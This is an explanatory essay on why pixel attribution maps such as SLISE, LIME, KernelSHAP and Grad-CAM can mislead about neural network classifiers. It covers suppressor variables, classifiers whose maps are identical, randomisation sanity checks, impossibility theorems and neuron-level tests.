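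The first meaning is the right one for finding what could make a classifier fail. If a speck of dust on the sensor lowers the background pixel by 2 in the third photograph, the score rises from −1 to 1 and the classifier misclassifies the photograph. A map that left this pixel blank would not show that weakness. Wilming and colleagues accept that influence can be useful for debugging, but argue that people usually assume a highlighted variable is related to the class. For example, suppose a marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who sees that sex influences the model's diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk, or may reject an accurate model for using an irrelevant variable.

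Audits for discrimination face a similar problem. Haufe and colleagues (2026) discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone can't show whether the model is using sex to predict job performance or to remove differences between the sexes from another variable.

They also question whether a model can be said to "use" a suppressor. In the lighting example, the score is the same in bright and dim light because a change in lighting affects both pixels and the two effects cancel out. The score changes only if something such as dust, damage or deliberate tampering alters one pixel without the other. The suppressor's influence is therefore a real property of the classifier, but it describes unusual changes to the image better than differences among ordinary photographs.

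The second meaning is also difficult to apply, because a pixel can be unrelated to the class on its own and still be part of the evidence. In the tetromino task with sign combinations, each shape is positive in half the images of each class. No single pixel in either shape is associated with the class, yet the benchmark counts them all as important because the two shapes together determine the class. The same is true of x₁ and x₂ in the PatternLocal example. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge the problem for objects that can appear anywhere in a photograph, where the evidence may lie entirely in the relations between pixels. In such cases, deciding which pixels matter requires knowing how the images were produced. Benchmark designers know this, but it is usually unknown for real photographs.

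Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the variables that count as important under both meanings. Showing the two maps side by side would preserve more information. For a roughly linear relationship, the combinations would mean the following.

| Surrogate's coefficient | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Not zero | The surrogate uses the pixel, and the pixel varies with the score |
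| Not zero | Zero | The pixel may be a suppressor |
| Zero | Not zero | The pixel varies with the score, but the surrogate doesn't need it |
| Zero | Zero | The pixel has no visible role in this set of images |

The third row includes the duplicate pixels that a lasso leaves blank. The second map would take little extra work with SLISE, because the analyst already has the real images and the surrogate's output for each.

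### How often suppressors get large weights

The examples so far contain suppressors by design, so they can't show how common the problem is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues' original examples were special cases with weak signals. They tested this using real brain activity as the noise, recorded on 38 usable channels from electrodes implanted in one resting epilepsy patient. They divided the recordings into two made-up conditions and added an artificial signal to one. They varied the number of channels with the signal from 2 to 38, and the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the variation in the noise.

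A support vector machine and a sparse method that selects whole channels both gave weight to channels without the signal, but only when the signal was weak. Such channels rarely ranked among the top ten, and the sparse method had fewer of them. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, mainly when the signal was strong, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

The results probably depend on how much the classifier gains by cancelling noise. In the two-variable formula, the ratio of the weights depends only on the noise, so a stronger signal wouldn't reduce the suppressor's relative weight. But cancelling noise improves accuracy less as the signal gets stronger, so a classifier with a penalty on its weights may then leave out the suppressor. SLISE's penalties can likewise blank the background pixel if the lighting barely varies, but it varies a lot in the four photographs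 above. With a tolerance of 0.6, a surrogate that used only the object pixel could match at most two of the four scores, so SLISE would keep the background pixel unless the penalty were strong.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlations between channels, although correlated noise is what makes a suppressor useful. Neighbouring pixels often have strongly correlated noise, so the results of their study may be too optimistic for images. They also point out that the strength of the signal in a real dataset is hard to know. Wilming and colleagues recommend running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For a pixel map, an analyst could add a faint known mark to half of a set of real images, train a classifier to detect it, and check how much of the map's colour falls outside the mark.

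## What the map leaves out about the network's features

Even a map that puts all its colour on a known mark doesn't show how the network recognises the mark. A deep network's layers are made up of units, or neurons, which are small calculations that each output one number. The network's internal features are the patterns, such as edges or pen strokes, that make these units respond. A pixel map shows only how each pixel affects the final score. One pixel can contribute to many features, and one feature usually depends on several pixels at once, so networks that detect different patterns can have the same map.

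### Both pixels or either pixel

Suppose one classifier outputs 1 when two pixels are both black and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 when at least one of them is black. With white as 0 and black as 1, least squares on the four possible images gives these surrogates:

both: −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

either: 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

| Pixels | "Both" classifier | Its surrogate | "Either" classifier | Its surrogate |
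|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One black | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Black, black | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Each surrogate is off by 0.25 on every image, and both have an R² of 2/3. The surrogates differ only in the intercept, which a pixel map doesn't show. A third classifier that averages the two pixels has the same map, but its surrogate fits perfectly.

The calculations inside the networks can be quite different. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the "both" rule. The "either" rule can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), where the unit responds only when both pixels are white. The maps are identical even though one network detects a two-pixel stroke and the other detects blank space.

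KernelSHAP also fails to distinguish the two classifiers. If the explained image has two black pixels and the replacement value is white, both classifiers get coefficients of ½ and ½ and an intercept of 0. SLISE gives them different maps, but neither map shows the rule. With a small tolerance and a weak penalty, it colours one pixel for the "both" classifier and neither pixel for the "either" classifier, because a constant score of 1 already matches the "either" classifier on three of the four images.

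Least squares also gives a blank map for a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two pixels is black. This classifier's output equals the output for "either pixel is black" minus the output for "both pixels are black". Each of those outputs has a coefficient of 0.5 on each pixel, so the difference has coefficients of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

### Patterns that can move

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions, so they can detect a stroke in several places. Pooling layers then combine the responses from nearby positions, which makes the exact location matter less. A pixel map cannot represent a feature such as "a horizontal stroke somewhere in this area".

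For example, a classifier might take 2 × 2 images with one black stroke, which fills either a row or a column, and output 1 for a horizontal stroke and 0 for a vertical one. Every pixel is black in one of the two horizontal images and one of the two vertical ones, so no pixel on its own helps predict the class. A least-squares surrogate with any penalty gives all four pixels a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.5 for every image.

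SLISE can produce a more misleading map here. To explain the image with a stroke in the top row, it can give the top pixels coefficients of ½ and the bottom pixels −½. This formula matches the classifier exactly on the explained image and both vertical strokes. The map suggests that ink in the bottom row counts against "horizontal", but the classifier outputs 1 for a stroke that fills the bottom row, while the formula predicts −1.

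EMNIST digits are consistently centred, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The base of a 2 can still be a few pixels higher in one person's handwriting than in another's.

### What the single line confirmed

Björklund and colleagues point out that people may see pen strokes where a neural network receives separate pixels. They expect SLISE to explain a digit in terms of pixels because pixels are the network's inputs. But the network's later layers work with combinations of pixels, and some of those combinations may well be strokes.

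Björklund and colleagues tested an image of a single horizontal line, and the network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2. They designed the image after seeing the purple band in the map, so the result confirms a prediction from the map. It also shows that the network can favour "2" without the top half of the digit.

The result doesn't show whether the network has a line detector. A formula that adds up the effects of separate black pixels would also give the line a high score. Removing every other pixel from the line would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the pixels' effects on the logit add up and are about equal, the line should lose about half its effect. If the network responds to unbroken strokes, the line could lose much more. Moving the line up a few pixels would test whether its position matters as much as the map suggests.

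The map also didn't show that the network's second choice would be a 6, because the surrogate combines all nine other digits into "not 2". Björklund and colleagues say that adding the top half of a 2 would make "6" less likely. They had looked only for an image with a high probability of "2".

A more demanding test would compare the surrogate's logit with the network's, which is log(0.663/0.337), or about 0.68, for the line. If the two were very different for the same image, the map would be broadly right but based on the wrong formula.

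### Using SLISE on internal units

SLISE can use the outputs of a network's units as variables instead of pixels. If the surrogate for the "both" classifier used the output of the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) as its variable, a coefficient of 1 would reproduce the classifier exactly. But someone would then have to work out what the unit responds to.

Björklund and colleagues tried this on a handwritten 3. They recorded the network's activations for real digits at the layer between the last convolutional stage and the first fully connected layer. They then used SLISE, with a tolerance of 0.5 and an L1 penalty of 9, to fit a linear formula from these activations to the score for "3". This surrogate covers only the fully connected layers, because its inputs are the output of the convolutional layers.

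Björklund and colleagues interpreted the units using activation maximisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase one unit's activation. The usual starting point is random noise, but they started from the 3. Pooling means several shifted versions of a pattern can activate a unit equally well, and they wanted the version that lined up with the digit. An L2 penalty removed colour from pixels that didn't affect the unit.

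They showed the six units with the largest terms, meaning activation times coefficient.

| Unit | What its image seems to show |
|---|---|
| 18 | Empty space between the centre and the top, with ink above and below |
| 26 | Edges around the lower arc, and the horizontal line in the middle |
| 17 | Two diagonals that meet at the centre of the 3 |
| 11 and 13 | Empty space in the lower half |
| 29 | Nothing that seems related to a 3 |

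Unit 18 describes a 3 fairly well, and SLISE gives it a large weight. "Ink here, a gap below it, then more ink" is a relation between pixels, which a map of separate pixels can't show. Unit 26 combines two patterns, so its name would have to be a list. Unit 29 is harder to explain. Its term was among the six largest, so either the network uses something that people don't associate with 3s, or the image doesn't represent what usually activates the unit.

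Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network's features seem reasonable, but acknowledge that this kind of explanation is demanding because the reader has to interpret several images as well as a linear formula. A unit may match several features, or be only one of several units needed for a single feature. They suggest that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, could make the images clearer.

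Starting from the 3 also makes the images weaker evidence, because the procedure may find a nearby pattern that suits a 3 even if the unit responds just as strongly to something else. Starting from other digits, or looking at the real images that activate each unit most, would check this. Activation maximisation also creates artificial images, which SLISE avoids.

### Similar predictions, different maps

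Networks that do a task about equally well might be expected to have maps that agree on what matters. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this on people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures looked. After leaving out pictures meant to be unrealistic, they used 1,367 pictures with ratings from 25 people.

They took six networks that other researchers had already trained on images and kept their layers fixed. For each, they trained a small network on top to predict the average rating. They did this ten times per architecture, with different random starting weights and different splits of the pictures. They then made maps with three methods:

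- Grad-CAM, which weights the activations in a late convolutional layer by their gradients.
- LIME, with up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 altered copies of each picture.
- Multiscale pixel masking, which covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels across at every position.

The table gives averages. The agreement columns show correlations between maps from the ten variants of one architecture.

| Architecture | Correlation with people's ratings | Grad-CAM agreement | LIME agreement | LIME's R² |
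|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The ten variants of one architecture mostly agreed, but some agreement was to be expected because they shared the same fixed layers and differed only in the small network on top. Pixel masking was too slow for this comparison, at about two hours per picture for all 60 variants.

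Agreement between architectures was much weaker. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten Grad-CAM or LIME maps for each architecture, and used one variant per architecture for pixel masking. Correlations between architectures were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and relatively low for LIME. For pixel masking they were close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks, at 0.35. The masking correlations varied a lot between pictures, though, and were above 0.5 on some.

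Random noise in LIME is unlikely to explain the low agreement between its maps, since maps for variants of the same architecture agreed well and averaging ten maps reduces the noise further. Poor fit could explain part of it. On average, LIME's surrogates left between 40% and 56% of the variation in the networks' outputs unexplained, and R² for individual pictures ranged from 0.21 to 0.82.

The weak agreement between the networks' maps shows that a network can predict people's ratings without revealing which parts of a picture people rely on. Someone who used only one architecture could have published a stable, plausible map without learning that another network gave a different one. Each map may still be accurate for its own network, because different networks may use different cues.

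The study has some evidence for this reply. Ratings of authenticity and picture quality were strongly correlated (0.84), so a network could predict one by tracking the other. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain, the VGG networks' predictions barely correlated with what remained (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' predictions had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks were apparently tracking quality, and their Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks.

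Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, higher than any single architecture achieved. The networks may have used partly different information, but averaging also reduces random errors. LIME's surrogates fitted this combined predictor better, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the correlation between LIME's maps and the masking maps of the same predictor was only about 0.5 to 0.6. Some disagreement therefore comes from the explanation methods, not the networks.

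### Maps of networks with random weights

Another way to test a map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the original network learned about the classes.

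"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested gradient maps and several related methods on photographs, digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the paper's randomization tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed when the network's parameters were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier.

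In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of many layers. The correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high when they ignored the signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. These methods multiply gradients by the pixel values or something close to them, so the object's shape shows through whatever the gradients are. This is a good reason to keep the signs in a pixel map, and not to trust a map just because it shows the object's shape.

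*Playing the network backward* (2026) tests LIME and SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues did not, on 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Fully randomising VGG-16 and a vision transformer changed how the maps ranked the pixels considerably. But the edges in the maps from before and after randomisation still had a correlation of about 0.86, because LIME and KernelSHAP got their superpixels from the photograph. The familiar outlines in a LIME map are therefore no evidence that the network recognised the object.

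When SLISE is run on single pixels, it uses no superpixels and doesn't multiply its raw-value coefficients by the explained image. However, its ridge penalty could produce smooth, stroke-like bands even for a network with random weights. A second map made from a randomised network would show how much of the pattern comes from the handwriting and the penalty.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

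Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but argue that the parameter test is a poor way to rank methods. One problem is that it rewards noise. A common score for the test, the structural similarity index, depends on how two maps vary together, so a method that drew new random dots each time would score extremely well even though its maps would contain no information.

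Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should stay partly the same when the test randomises only the top layers, because the lower layers keep their learned weights. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the grass should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so similar maps were appropriate.

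In experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the parameter test but clearly beat plain gradients on a test that covers the highest-ranked regions and measures the change in the output. The second result is evidence that its maps find influential regions, but the method is still a poor choice for someone who wants to know what the top layers have learned.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the test generates the random weights. Binder and colleagues cite work in which the same explanation method passed on one task and failed on another.

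People still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several because of these objections. *FedXCrop* (2026), a November study of crop disease, applied it to 40 photographs of apple leaves. After the classifier layer was randomized, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the next block was also randomized, then fell to 0.32 with the block below that.

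*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from simple image structure rather than from what the classifier learned. Binder and colleagues' explanation fits the late fall at least as well. If the map depended only on the photograph, randomising more layers wouldn't have changed it so much. The map seems to depend heavily on weights learned in the earlier layers.

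### What the impossibility theorems cover

A map can depend on the network's weights and still fail to answer a particular question about the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The values for all the features add up to the model's output for the explained input minus its average output over some reference inputs.
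- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP values have both properties. The theorem concerns questions about small changes to the input, such as whether making one pixel slightly darker would raise the score. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on the feature's value is guaranteed to answer these questions better than guessing.

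An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's value, x, is 0.5 and the replacement value is 0. Model A's score is 2x. Model B's score rises faster, to 1.2 at x = 0.4, then falls by 0.2 for each further increase of 0.1 in x.

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

By completeness, the pixel's value is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. Making the pixel slightly darker raises A's score and lowers B's, so a reader can't tell from the value of 1 which will happen. The proof extends this idea by keeping any desired behaviour near the input and changing the function further away until the feature gets any chosen value.

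The value of 1 correctly measures how much the score changes if the pixel goes from 0 to 0.5. KernelSHAP maps are therefore meaningful, but their colours don't show whether a small change to a pixel would raise or lower the score.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are enough to answer the question for small enough changes. They expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but haven't proved one. SLISE's raw-value coefficients don't have to add up to a difference in outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them either, but they can have the same weakness. For example, if every image in the dataset had a value of 0 or 0.5 at this pixel, SLISE would fit a slope of 2 to both models.

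Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. On images of digits, clothing and small colour photographs, every method did about as well as guessing.

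This is weak evidence against LIME as people normally use it on images. The version in the experiment had no superpixels and used ridge regression to fit 784 coefficients, one for each pixel of a digit, to only 100 noisy copies of the image. The poor results for gradients are stronger evidence, because gradients can be calculated exactly.

One recommendation is to decide on the question first, then test the network directly. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, by one calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of networks whose output changes by more than 1% when those pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach is better for checking a specific suspicion about a few pixels than for testing a whole image.

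### Dropping completeness

Another response is to question the properties themselves. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness is very restrictive when combined with two other common requirements: a feature with no effect gets zero, and the values for a sum of models equal the sum of their values. For a smooth model, any method that meets all three gives roughly the gradient times the difference between the input and the reference, with an error that depends on how curved the model is, so different methods could share the same faults.

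One alternative keeps only the requirement about sums and builds explanations from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a pixel's value is the model's average output when that pixel stays fixed and the others vary. In the example with four black and white images, when both pixels are black, each gets ½ for the "both" classifier and 1 for the "either" classifier, so this method separates the two rules that least squares confused. However, each pixel would also get ½ for a classifier that always outputs ½, so the method confuses that classifier with the "both" classifier.

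*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of a separate result about correlated features. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single full ranking can be faithful to all of them. The lasso is the extreme case because it makes an all-or-nothing choice between correlated features. The theorem applies to SLISE's surrogates when several formulas fit the data equally well, even if the network never changes.

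### Measuring neurons directly

A pixel map explains one score, so it can't show whether a unit responds to the same pattern in different places or in different images. Researchers who study individual neurons can check this by recording a neuron's activation on many inputs, some with a concept and some without. For the 2 × 2 images, a unit that responded to strokes in both rows would be a good candidate for a horizontal stroke detector, even though the least-squares map was blank at every pixel.

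Such readings need their own tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* (November 2026) sets out nine checks for measuring neurons with a collection of text prompts. Two are compulsory and test whether the result differs from what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone. The other seven show how much the result depends on choices such as the number and length of the prompts. A researcher has to repeat the checks for every new model or set of prompts.

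To find out whether the network uses a neuron for its answer, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the class score changes, because activations alone don't show this.
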